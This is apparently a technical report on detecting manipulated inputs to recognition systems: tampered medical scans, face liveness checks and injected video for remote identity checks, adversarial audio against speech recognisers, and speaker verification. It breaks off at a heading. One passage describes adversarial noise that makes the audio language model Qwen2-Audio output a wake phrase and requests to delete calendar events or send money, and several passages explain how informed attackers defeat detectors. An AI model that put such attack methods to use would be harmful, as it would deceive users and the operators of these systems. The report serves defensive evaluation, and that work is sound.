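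The maker of a recognition system can follow the FDA's advice only as far as the hospital's equipment allows. If the scanner doesn't sign its images, the system can verify that a scan came from the hospital's archive, but it can't rule out that someone altered it there.

The FDA addresses AI more specifically in a draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to the National Law Review, the draft's list of threats includes inputs crafted to deceive a model. The security company Blue Goat Cyber reported that it was still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA marks it "not for implementation".

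### Responding to an alert

Under the 2026 guidance, manufacturers should also consider what a device does when authentication fails. For a scan, the options differ in how long the patient waits and how much radiation the patient receives.

| Response | Cost to the patient | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model's result | Little delay if a radiologist reads the scan anyway | The attacker changed the anatomy |
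| Request the original | A short wait and no radiation | No separate copy exists, or it was altered too |
| Refer to a person | A wait for a specialist | The change is too realistic to see |
| Repeat the scan | A new appointment, plus radiation for CT, X-ray and mammography | Malware alters the new scan as well |

Repeating every flagged scan would do more harm than good. Suppose a hospital performs 50,000 chest CT scans a year, an attacker alters one in 10,000, and a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. The detector would catch four of the five altered scans and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so the hospital would repeat 250 genuine scans for each altered one it found. Each repeat of a standard chest CT would expose the patient to roughly 6 millisieverts, about two years of natural background radiation.

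Requesting the original for the same alarms would mean about three automatic comparisons a day. The scanner or an offline backup may still hold a copy that the attacker could not reach. If the two files match, the hospital can rule out any tampering that happened after the copy was made, and release the model's result. If they differ, the radiologist should use the original, and the security team should check other scans sent by the same route.

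Without a trusted copy of the scan, the response depends on the suspected attack. Faint noise misleads only the model, so the radiologist can read the scan without the model's result. If someone may have added or removed a tumour, rereading the same image provides weak evidence. The radiologist should know about the suspicion and compare the scan with earlier ones and with other test results. If the treatment depends on the doubtful area, a repeat scan makes sense, preferably on a different machine. It should use MRI or ultrasound where these can answer the question, to avoid radiation.

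Waiting can also harm the patient. The FDA lists delayed diagnosis and treatment among the dangers of cyber incidents, and cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. For a suspected stroke, the radiologist should read the scan immediately, without the model's result, while the software looks for the original image.

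## Remote identity checks by face

A bank that opens accounts online has to accept pictures from its applicants' own phones, whereas a hospital controls its scanners. Attack detectors for these pictures are commercial products, unlike the research prototypes for cars and hospitals. Howard, Plesh and colleagues tested nine of these products in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026). Customers were already using eight of them in 2024.

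### From selfie to decision

To open a bank account, an applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. One program checks that the document is genuine. A liveness check, the attack detector in this system, examines the selfie for signs that the camera recorded a photo, a screen or a mask instead of a live person. The recognition model, a face matcher, compares the selfie with the photo on the document and scores their similarity. If all three results are good enough, the bank accepts the applicant. Otherwise it can ask for another selfie, refuse the application, or pass the case to staff.

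Each check covers a different fraud.

| What the fraudster does | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Holds a photo of the victim up to the camera | Liveness check |
| Shows their own face with the victim's stolen document | Face matcher |
| Shows their own face with a forged document that carries their photo | Document check |
| Feeds a video of the victim into the app | Check of the camera and device |

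The face matcher has to reject look-alikes with stolen documents, but it does this less well than its usual error rates suggest. In a US government test, the median matcher wrongly matched two different people about 11 times as often when they were demographically similar, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

A genuine applicant has to pass every check, so wrongful refusals add up. If the liveness check wrongly refuses 4.8% of genuine applicants and the matcher refuses 1% of the rest, 5.8% are refused in total, not counting errors in the document check.

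### Passive and active liveness checks

A passive check analyses a picture or video that the app has already taken. The edge of a sheet of paper, or fingers around a tablet, can reveal that the face is a photo. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports that every algorithm NIST tested made more errors when NIST zoomed in on such attacks until neither clue was visible.

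In an active check, the applicant has to do something a printed photo can't, such as blink or turn their head. Other checks use the phone's hardware to flash coloured light at the face or measure its depth with a distance sensor. These checks give the detector evidence that a single ordinary picture doesn't contain, but they require the app to control the capture.

### APCER and BPCER

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects. APCER is 100% minus the true positive rate, and BPCER is the false positive rate.

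In NIST's 2023 evaluation, Ngan and colleagues ran 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 stored images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. For each type of attack, the table gives the lowest APCER when the threshold refused 1% of genuine images, and the lowest BPCER when it let 1% of attacks through.

| Impersonation attack | APCER at 1% BPCER | BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|
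| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST kept some attack types secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to them. The best algorithm differed from one attack to another, so no single product would give a bank all of these results. Against every impersonation attack, adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single algorithm. A bank could do the same by buying several products.

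Ngan and colleagues suggest different priorities for different operators. An automatic border gate, where fraud is rare and queues are expensive, should limit BPCER. A bank protecting access to accounts should limit APCER and accept more refusals.

### The 2025 rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested newer products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and the results came out in 2026. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, reports that 645 volunteers took part at the Maryland Test Facility, using three phone models. Class A attacks used printouts and screens, class B used masks and cut-out photos, and class C used methods that need special hardware or more money.

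DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how many systems met them.

| Requirement | Active systems (of 6) | Passive systems (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| BPCER threshold or better | 2 | 8 |
| APCER threshold or better | 3 | 1 |
| All thresholds | 1 | 1 |

Most passive products were therefore convenient for honest users but let through too many attacks of at least one kind. DHS published the results under code names, and several vendors have since identified their own. Paravision's PAD-P9 was the only passive system to meet every threshold, with a BPCER of about 0.5% and an APCER of 1.7%. The next-lowest APCER among passive systems was eight times as high, at about 14%. Idemia Public Security's PAD-A5 was the only active system to meet every threshold, with a BPCER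 of 4.8% and an APCER of 3.3%, so the APCER threshold must have been at least 3.3%. That is looser than the 3% threshold in a similar DHS demonstration in 2024.

PAD-A2 accepted no attacks. Its vendor reports in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that it refused 3.4% of genuine users on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones, which put it over the 5% BPCER threshold. In an earlier laboratory test for certification, the same vendor's technology had accepted no attacks and refused no genuine users. Perfect certification results are evidently a poor guide to how often a product will refuse genuine users when hundreds of volunteers use it.

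Incode, which supplied the passive system with the second-lowest APCER, explains that DHS reports the rate only for the attack subtype that worked best within the worst class. A product that stops three subtypes completely and misses 13% of a fourth gets an APCER of 13%. Incode has an interest in saying so, but the method makes sense, since a fraudster who knows a product's weakness will use that subtype. The published BPCER also seems to be the rate for the phone on which the product did worse, because PAD-A2's iPhone rate made it miss the threshold.

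Comparisons between the passive and active groups need more care, because the passive systems processed images that DHS had already collected, while volunteers used the active systems from start to finish. Paravision describes PAD-P9 as about ten times as fast as the best active system, but PAD-P9's 2.3 seconds are computing time, while the active system's 23 seconds include the time the user took. Paravision also claims better security than the best active system, which is true if that system is PAD-A5 but not if it is PAD-A2. The group names are also misleading. Identy.io says that PAD-A2 asks for no gestures, so it is passive in the usual sense, even though DHS tested it with live users in the active group.

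### What the rates mean for a bank

| System | Genuine users refused, per 100,000 | Attacks accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PAD-P9 | 500 | 17 |
| PAD-A5 | 4,800 | 33 |
| PAD-A2 | 3,400 (Android) to 6,000 (iPhone) | 0 |

The zero for PAD-A2 doesn't guarantee that no attack will succeed. A system that stops 100 attacks out of 100 could still have a true APCER of up to 3%.

Suppose a bank receives 100 attacks for every 100,000 genuine applicants (an invented rate). With PAD-P9, it refuses about 598 people, of whom one in six is a fraudster. With PAD-A5, it refuses about 4,897, of whom one in 51 is a fraudster. If staff spend five minutes on each refusal, they spend 50 hours in total with PAD-P9 and 408 with PAD-A5.

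Choosing between PAD-P9 and PAD-A2 is harder. At the same attack rate, PAD-A2 would prevent 1.7 more frauds but refuse between 2,900 and 5,500 more honest applicants. It is the better choice only if a successful fraud costs at least 1,700 times as much as a refusal, or 3,200 times if all the applicants have iPhones. The real difference in refusals may be smaller, because PAD-A2's include problems with live capture that didn't affect PAD-P9 in the rally.

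If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fraudster with ten attempts against PAD-P9 would succeed in 16% of cases. The bank therefore has to limit attempts, although an honest applicant in a badly lit room may need several.

### Light, phones and age

Howard and colleagues measured how much capture conditions matter. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Some sat in office light or near darkness while staff guided them. All of them also used an app that gave on-screen instructions and took the picture automatically. The vendors had set their nine passive products to refuse about 1% of genuine users. The table shows the refusal rates for four of the nine on whichever phone did worst.

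| System | Office light | Low light | Automatic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| C | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| G | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Seven of the nine systems refused fewer than 3% of users in office light. Four stayed below 3% with automatic capture, and only system G did in low light. The phone mattered as much as the lighting. In low light, system C refused 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung. A bank that tested system C only in its own office would have missed these differences.

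Across all products, low light raised the odds of a refusal about fourfold and automatic capture doubled them. If low light affected PAD-P9 as much as the average product, it would refuse about 2,000 of every 100,000 genuine users in low light instead of 500. The study included no attacks, so it can't show whether the products also missed more fraud in low light. The results do suggest asking refused applicants to find better light before involving staff.

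In the 2024 demonstration, active systems wrongly refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that refusals were significantly higher for older users in 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type, so one bad product can't explain the gap. Older users may find it harder to follow the prompts in time, but the error rates alone don't establish the cause.

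The same demonstration found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone in active systems. For each demographic group, one or two of the 15 passive systems had a significant difference. Ngan and colleagues also found that differences in refusals between groups depended on the algorithm, with no obvious trend against any one race or sex. These results don't show that a particular product treats everyone alike, so a buyer would need that product's own results by group.

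### Why a liveness check can miss injected video

A liveness check looks for traces of an object in front of the camera, such as the border of a screen or the surface of a mask. An injected video leaves no such traces because the attacker holds nothing up to the camera. If the video is a stolen recording of the victim, it also shows a live person, even though the victim isn't the one applying for an account. Active checks, which ask the person to blink or turn, can also fail because software can animate the victim's face with the attacker's movements.

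Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, argues that good liveness checks have encouraged injection attacks. Current products easily detect a video played on a screen, so attackers send the video directly to the system, which also preserves its quality. Carta cites a 783% increase in these attacks in 2024, a figure from iProov, which develops liveness checks. Without the starting number, the increase could be from 10 attacks to 88 or from 10,000 to 88,300.

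Neither NIST's error rates nor the rally's apply to injection, because NIST excluded it and the rally's attacks were all things shown to a camera. Identy.io itself warns that liveness detection on captured images is no longer sufficient. It says its own app prevents injection but gives no rate for detecting it.

To detect an injection, the app has to examine where the video came from. It can check that it is running on a real phone, not a computer imitating one, that the camera is physical, and that nobody has modified the app. It can also compare a session's metadata, such as the camera's stated model and the timing of its frames, with what that phone normally produces. A camera could sign its frames, as a scanner can sign a medical image.

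The attacker owns the phone and can take as long as they need to alter it. Ngan and colleagues note that a virtual camera on a personal device is not easy to tell from a physical one. Honest users can also trigger an alarm, for instance when a video-call program has installed a virtual camera on their laptop.

An invented example shows why a bank should combine evidence from the device with evidence from the picture. If one applicant in 1,000 injects a video, and a device check flags 90% of injections and 1% of honest sessions, about 8% of its alarms are real. Suppose a second detector looks for signs of a computer-generated face, flags 80% of injected videos and 5% of genuine ones, and makes errors independently of the device check. When both raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is 59%. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for neighbouring video frames, because a virtual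 camera on a laptop does not change how the applicant's face looks.

### CEN/TS 18099 and ISO/IEC 25456

The European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing injection detection, in November 2024. Carta, its editor, says its central distinction is between the delivery method and the injected content.

| | Delivery method | Injected content |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | How the false data gets into the system | What the false data shows |
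| Examples | Virtual camera, capture card, imitated phone, replacement of real images in transit | Stolen recording, swapped or animated face, fully synthetic face |
| Defences | Camera tamper checks, session metadata, protection of the app's code | Detection of replays and editing traces, random prompts, human operators |

The distinction between delivery method and content matters because one delivery method can carry any content. A detector trained on face swaps may miss an unaltered recording of the victim, but a check that recognises the virtual camera stops both. If the attacker finds a new delivery method, only the content check can still detect the attack. The specification also covers other biometrics, including voice, where the injected content can be a cloned voice.

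In its test, unlike in the rally, a laboratory looks for an attack that gets past the system, tries to reproduce it, and rates how difficult it was. The three levels (basic, substantial and high) differ in the number of attacks and the days of testing. The result can't be converted into acceptances per 1,000 attacks. A pass means one team found no reproducible attack in the time allowed, and Carta adds that no system is invulnerable. A bank that wants both kinds of evidence has to ask for an injection test as well as APCER and BPCER.

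ISO/IEC 25456 is a planned international standard on the same subject. A joint group of the cybersecurity and biometrics committees began work on it in January 2025, and Carta still described it as a future standard that April. Carta is also its editor. He has clear expertise, but he also has a clear commercial interest in making such tests compulsory, because he directs CLR Labs, a company that carries them out.

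### Adversarial examples against the face check

A fraudster could also compute changes to a picture that make the liveness check or the face matcher err. Someone wearing glasses with a printed pattern is a live person, so the liveness check would be right to accept them, and the pattern would have to fool the matcher. Someone holding up the victim's photo already has a face that matches, so they would aim the changes at the liveness check.

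Adversarial examples are not named among the rally's published attack classes. NIST disclosed only three of the nine attack types it used, so the other six may include them. The standard's definition of a presentation attack is broad enough to include them, because it covers any object that someone presents to the sensor to interfere with the system. CEN/TS 18099 could cover them too, as altered content, but Carta's examples of altered content are swapped, animated and blended faces.

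The low APCERs therefore apply to fraudsters who show ordinary photos and masks, not to informed attackers who optimise a picture against a particular product. Informed attackers could succeed much more often, as Levy and colleagues did against medical defences. Combining several products may not solve this, since one of those defences already combined several models. However, Levy and colleagues mostly knew the details of the systems they attacked, so their results don't apply directly to a liveness check on a vendor's server.

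A bank could add a detector for adversarial examples, such as Falcon, after training it on faces. But Falcon's tests used digital images, so they provide little evidence that it would detect printed glasses worn in front of a phone camera.

Injection makes adversarial examples easier to use, because the changes to the image don't have to work after being photographed. But a fraudster who has optimised the picture still has to pass a check of the camera and device, which doesn't depend on the pixels.

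## Speech recognition and voice commands

A voice assistant turns sound into text and often acts on the text before anyone reads it. If someone manipulates the sound, the user may notice only after the assistant has unlocked a door or sent a message.

### From microphone to command

A microphone turns air pressure into a series of numbers, typically 16,000 a second for speech. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes four further stages. The software cuts the series into short frames and summarises the frequencies in each. An acoustic model matches the frames to phonemes, the smallest units of speech sound. A dictionary model assembles the phonemes into words, and a language model adjusts the words to fit their context. Some newer recognition models combine several of these stages in one network. Another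 program then matches the transcript to a command and carries it out.

An adversarial example is audio with faint noise added to make the model more likely to transcribe other words. People hardly notice the noise, partly because a loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in frequency, but the model still processes both. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a person hears "I wish you wouldn't", while one recognition model transcribes "A sight for sore eyes".

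The noise can be very quiet. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recognition model, with noise about 45 decibels quieter than the speech. A person talking is only about 31 decibels louder than the background noise of a quiet room.

### Digital files and sound played in a room

An attacker who uploads a file to a transcription service controls every value in the audio the model receives. Two of the attacks that Hussain and colleagues tried on such files succeeded on all 100 recordings.

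When sound is played through the air, the loudspeaker strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, walls add echoes, other noises mix in, and the microphone adds distortion. Noise that depends on exact values may no longer work after these changes. An attack designed to work in simulated rooms succeeded with only 47 of the 100 recordings.

Attacks played through the air can still work. Hussain and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Devil's Whisper*, which hid commands in music and played them to devices with Google, Amazon and Microsoft assistants. The attack succeeded with 98% of the commands tried, but a different volume, distance or brand of loudspeaker could make it fail.

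### Transcribing an altered copy

WaveGuard, the attack detector by Hussain and colleagues, applies the idea behind feature squeezing to speech. The recognition model transcribes both the original audio and a slightly altered copy, and WaveGuard flags the audio as a likely attack if the transcripts differ by more than a threshold.

One way to measure the difference is to count the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one transcript into the other, then divide by the number of words in the longer transcript. The first three examples below are transcripts from the WaveGuard tests, and the fourth is invented.

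| Sound | Transcript of the original | Transcript of the altered copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sentence | i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about | the same | 0/9 = 0 |
| Attack on a file | browse to evil dot com | i'm sure i don't know what you' talking about | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| Attack designed for rooms | hey google cancel my medical appointment | hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment | 2/7 = 0.29 |
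| Genuine short command | call tim | call kim | 1/2 = 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.40, the detector catches the first attack, misses the second and wrongly flags the call to Tim. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches both attacks, but any two-word command with one misheard word still causes a false alarm. WaveGuard counts characters instead of words, which gives 0.14 for the second attack and 0.13 for the misheard name. This is an improvement, but the two values are still far too close for a reliable threshold.

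Hussain and colleagues compared five ways of altering audio to detect attacks. With the best settings, each classified 95 to 100% of recordings correctly for the three attacks that aimed at a particular phrase, but 83 to 92% for noise that only garbled the transcript. They note that a voice assistant needs an extremely low false positive rate. For two of the attacks, they report very high true positive rates with no false alarms, but they tested only 100 genuine recordings, so the real false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

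Informed attackers defeated three of the alterations (a lower sampling rate, coarser rounding and filtering) with fairly quiet noise. The AUC fell to between 0.11 and 0.45, worse than guessing. The other two alterations still had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.94 at a noise limit that defeated the first three. One rebuilds the sound from its loudness in frequency bands spaced like those of human hearing, and the other rebuilds it from a simple model of the vocal tract. Both keep little except what people hear or say, so the attacker's noise has to be louder to survive.

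They also failed when the attacker could use noise about 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech. People can hear that noise clearly, which protects a user who is in the room and paying attention, but doesn't help when the assistant is in an empty house or nobody listens to the file.

### Comparing a part with the whole

The detector in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) leaves the sound unchanged and has the model transcribe only the first part of a recording. It then compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. In genuine speech the two should agree, because the opening words don't depend much on what follows. An attack designed for the whole recording may fail when the model receives only the beginning, so that the two transcripts differ.

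Hussain and colleagues report that other researchers later fooled this detector every time by designing noise that worked for parts of different lengths. The method also needs enough speech to divide. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that it failed completely on recordings of one or two words, so it would not work for commands such as "lights off".

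### Asking several recognition models

An attack on one recognition model often fails on another. MVP-EARS, the detector by Zeng and colleagues, therefore sends each sound to several models at once. It converts their transcripts into a phonetic code, so words that sound alike count as equal, and scores their similarity. A small classifier then decides whether the scores look like those of genuine speech.

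One version of DeepSpeech transcribed a sound as "A sight for sore eyes", and the next version transcribed the same sound as "I wish you live". Google's and Amazon's cloud services both transcribed it correctly.

With all four models, MVP-EARS correctly classified 99.88% of 2,400 genuine and 2,400 manipulated sounds, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. If one command in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in five would be real, a far higher share than for most image detectors. However, the 0.04% is based on a single false alarm in 2,400 genuine recordings, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.2%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

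The design relies on each attack fooling only one model. In 2018, Zeng and colleagues knew of no systematic way to fool several at once, but a 2025 survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, lists several newer attacks built to transfer between models, including commercial ones. Zeng and colleagues had tried to prepare for such attacks by making up the similarity scores they would produce. A detector trained on one combination of fooled models caught as few as 10% of attacks on another. Training on several combinations raised the accuracy to 97%, but raised the false positive rate to 3.5%. These figures are only a rough guide because the tests used no actual audio.

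Zeng and colleagues also expect their detector to fail if the attacker's command is very similar to the spoken words. For example, "lock the door" and "unlock the door" differ by one word but have opposite consequences.

Sending every command to extra cloud services also takes time and gives more companies a recording of the user's voice. Running two versions of DeepSpeech on the same computer avoided both problems. It added less than 0.1 seconds per recording and had a false positive rate of 0.38%.

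### Measuring the model's uncertainty

*DistriBlock* (2023) uses the probabilities behind the transcript. At each step, the recognition model gives every token (a letter, word or part of a word) a probability p. The entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

is low if one token is almost certain and high if several are plausible. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.15, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.03. DistriBlock averages the entropy over all steps and compares the result with the averages for genuine speech. Variants use other features of the probabilities.

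DistriBlock works well against attackers who don't know about it. In tests by Pizarro and colleagues, its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 for English speech. But it needs the speech recognizer's full list of probabilities, so a customer can't use it with a cloud service that returns only text.

### Changing the numerical precision

PVP, the newest of these detectors, needs to see only the text, but it must be able to change the number format the model computes with. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 and divide them differently between range and precision. Switching formats causes tiny rounding differences that rarely matter for genuine speech but can disrupt an attack designed for one format.

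PVP transcribes each sound in all three formats and averages the word differences between the three pairs of transcripts to get a score. If two formats give "open the door" and the third gives "over the floor", the differences are 0, 2/3 and 2/3, so the score is 0.44. PVP raises an alarm if the score is unusually high for a genuine recording. It needs no extra training and took 0.08 seconds per recording on a powerful graphics card.

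Pizarro and colleagues tested PVP on four types of speech recognition model. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for two older designs, but only 0.75 to 0.78 for a Transformer and 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper, OpenAI's model. They say PVP rarely misclassifies genuine speech but give no false positive rate at a fixed threshold, so readers can't calculate what share of its alarms would be real.

Their other results help to explain the weak figures for the Transformer. One attack, which used noise inaudible to humans, still produced its exact target sentence in 93% of cases after a switch from FP32 to FP16 and in about 71% after a switch to BF16. All three transcripts were therefore identical in at least 64% of cases, which gave a score of zero. No score threshold can catch those attacks without also flagging every genuine sentence that the model transcribes consistently.

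Informed attackers always succeeded against PVP. Pizarro and colleagues also tried two combinations of PVP and DistriBlock, which have some authors in common. One combination uses PVP's score and the average entropy, and the other uses the average entropy in each of the three formats. The table shows the results for German speech. The last column gives the strength of the speech relative to the informed attacker's noise, where 0 decibels means they are equally strong.

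| Detector | AUC, uninformed attacker | AUC, informed attacker | Speech compared with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17 to 19 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 15 dB |
| PVP score and entropy | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8 to 10 dB |
| Entropy in three formats | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −1 to 4 dB |

*DistriBlock* had claimed that its detector either caught informed attacks with high accuracy or forced them to be so noisy that a noise filter would detect them. The newer test's AUC of about 0.7 is hard to reconcile with high accuracy, although that test didn't include the noise filter.

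Pizarro and colleagues emphasise that the combinations force the attacker to add audible noise. But the combination that forces the loudest noise detects the attack no better than guessing, so its protection depends on a person hearing the noise.

### Language models that take sound directly

Some newer assistants feed sound straight into a large language model, which can answer a question or call other software without producing a separate transcript. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, Qwen2-Audio, with full access to its parameters. They tried to use a burst of noise to make it output "Hey Qwen", alone or followed by a request to delete calendar events or send money. The noise worked every time when given to the model as a digital file.

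They then played the noise on a laptop and recorded it with a phone. An attack designed to withstand the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone worked in all ten runs, even when the model was instructed to ignore background noise, while an attack that did not account for those effects never worked. The tests checked only the model's text output. A real assistant might also have a separate wake-word detector or require a password before sending money.

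Sadasivan and colleagues also tried to disrupt the "Hey Qwen" attack by processing the sound before it reached the model. The table gives the attack's success rates.

| Processing | Digital file | Recorded from the loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction, full strength | 70% | 0% |
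| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbit/s | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbit/s | 50% | 0% |

EnCodec, a neural codec that compresses sound into a short series of codes and rebuilds it, did best. But the attack hadn't been designed to survive any of these treatments, and Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an informed attacker could adapt. They also don't report how well the model understood genuine commands after each treatment.

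### Why the benefit of compression depends on the attack

A neural codec represents a sound with entries from learned codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough version, and each further one adds some of the missing detail. A codec that uses few codebooks may remove the attack but also damage the speech, while one that uses many may preserve both.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested codecs as a defence against attacks designed to cause as many errors as possible. Without a defence, Whisper got 5% of words wrong on clean speech and 38% under a mild attack. Three neural codecs lowered the error rate under attack to between 9 and 11%, while two conventional codecs, MP3 and Opus, lowered it only to about 19%. For another model, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising the error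 rate from 10% to about 17%.

Prescott and colleagues then tried two attacks that took the codec into account. Whisper's error rate with the neural codecs was only about 7% under the first attack, although the attacker could make changes five times as large. This is weak evidence of protection, because the attack had made little progress in finding effective noise. The second attack was better suited to codecs and caused many more errors. It also removed most of the advantage of a medium number of codebooks, which had seemed the best choice.

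An operator who tested only the first two attacks would have overestimated the codec's protection and might have chosen the wrong setting. These results don't directly show what would happen to Qwen2-Audio, because making a model output a particular sentence is a different task from causing errors, but they are a reason not to rely on EnCodec's near-perfect score on that model.

### Accents, impaired speech and noise

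Detectors that compare transcripts rely on genuine speech giving stable results. Stable results are less likely when the recognition model already has difficulty recognizing the words. An unfamiliar accent, slurred speech or a noisy kitchen can leave two words almost equally probable, so that a small alteration changes the transcript. The uncertainty that DistriBlock measures may rise for the same reason.

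Some results support this concern. The accuracy of MVP-EARS fell below 80% when Zeng and colleagues added Kaldi, a recognition system that transcribed genuine speech poorly. One model that Pizarro and colleagues tested made errors in 32% of clear English sentences in FP16 and 59% in BF16, so the two formats must have disagreed on at least 27% of these sentences. PVP still had an AUC of 0.97 for this model because attacks changed the transcripts more, but a strict threshold would cause many false alarms.

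Zeng and colleagues also added loud noise to 118 genuine recordings, all of speakers with a US accent. People could still understand the speech, but the recognition model got more than 80% of the words wrong. MVP-EARS flagged over 90% of these recordings. Zeng and colleagues count these as detected attacks, but they would be false alarms if an honest user were speaking in a noisy place. The harm would be limited, since the transcript would be mostly wrong anyway.

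*DistriBlock* included noisy genuine speech in its tests. Hussain et al., Zeng et al. and Pizarro et al. don't give separate false positive rates for different accents or for people with impaired speech. An overall rate can hide large differences between speakers. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly flagged about every 13 days. If the rate for a person with slurred speech were 5%, it would happen about once a day. That person may also rely on the assistant because they can't use a switch.

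### What the assistant should do after an alarm

If the detector flags a harmless command, such as playing a song, the assistant can ask the user to repeat it. A person says the sentence slightly differently the second time, and if nobody in the room gave the command, nobody may answer. But an attacker with a loudspeaker nearby can play the sound again, and a user with an unfamiliar accent may be flagged a second time.

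Risky commands need confirmation through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. If the assistant asks "Send 500 euros to Alex?", a user who said something else will notice the mistake. A spoken "yes" is weak confirmation because the attacker can play that too, so a button on the user's phone is safer. Speaker recognition is a separate check that can also be attacked. The assistant could ask for confirmation before every payment or door unlock, whether or not the detector raises an alarm. Missed attacks would then do less harm, and the operator could set a higher detection threshold for other commands.

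Refusing a command makes sense if it is dangerous and nobody can confirm it, but robots need an exception for "stop". Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Embodied AI* that errors in a robot's perception carry through to its plans and movements, which can injure people. Someone with a hand caught in a robot arm may shout in a way that doesn't match any set of genuine recordings. The arm should stop even if the detector flags the command, as long as stopping is safe.

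WaveGuard, MVP-EARS and PVP are research prototypes, and their papers don't name any assistant, car or robot that uses them. Three of the four researchers who attacked Qwen2-Audio were at Google DeepMind, but they tested another company's model and didn't describe any attack detector in Google's products.

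## Speaker verification

A bank's phone line may need to know who is speaking as well as what they said. Speaker verification checks this by comparing the caller's voice with a recording of the customer. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that several US and European banks use it to speed up phone logins. It appealed to banks partly because customers already phoned them, so the check needed no other channel (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Another reason was that criminals had already obtained much of the personal data that banks used to ask callers for, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit quoted by the Californian broadcaster KQED.

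### From enrolment to decision

The customer first enrols by recording some speech. A deep network, the recognition model in this system, turns the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. On a later call, the network computes a second embedding, and the system measures how similar the two are. It accepts the caller if

similarity(enrolment, call) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the bank sets in advance.

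Suppose the threshold τ is 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1 (the scores are invented). The system accepts a customer who scores 0.72 on a good line and rejects a stranger who scores 0.10. When the same customer calls from a noisy street with a cold, they score 0.36 and the system wrongly rejects them. Lowering τ to 0.30 would let the customer in but would also admit more strangers.

The equal error rate (EER) summarises this trade-off. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine speakers refused equals the share of strangers accepted. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured EERs of 1.0 to 2.1% for four speaker models on a standard test. The strangers in that test spoke in their own voices and did not try to mislead the model.

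### Recordings, clones and adversarial sounds

| Attack | What reaches the bank | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | The customer's real voice, recorded earlier | Distortion from a loudspeaker and a second microphone |
| Cloned voice | New sentences in a computer-generated copy of the customer's voice | Flaws left by the speech generator |
| Adversarial sound | The attacker's own voice with faint added noise | The noise itself, or a similarity score that changes easily |

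A detector for one of these attacks can miss the others because each attack leaves a different trace. A cloned voice fed directly into the call has no loudspeaker distortion, and a replayed recording has no flaws from a speech generator. An adversarial sound is mostly human speech, and a person listening would hear the attacker, not the customer. A good clone resembles the customer so closely that its score may stay high even after a detector for adversarial sounds alters the audio.

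### AdvSV 2.0

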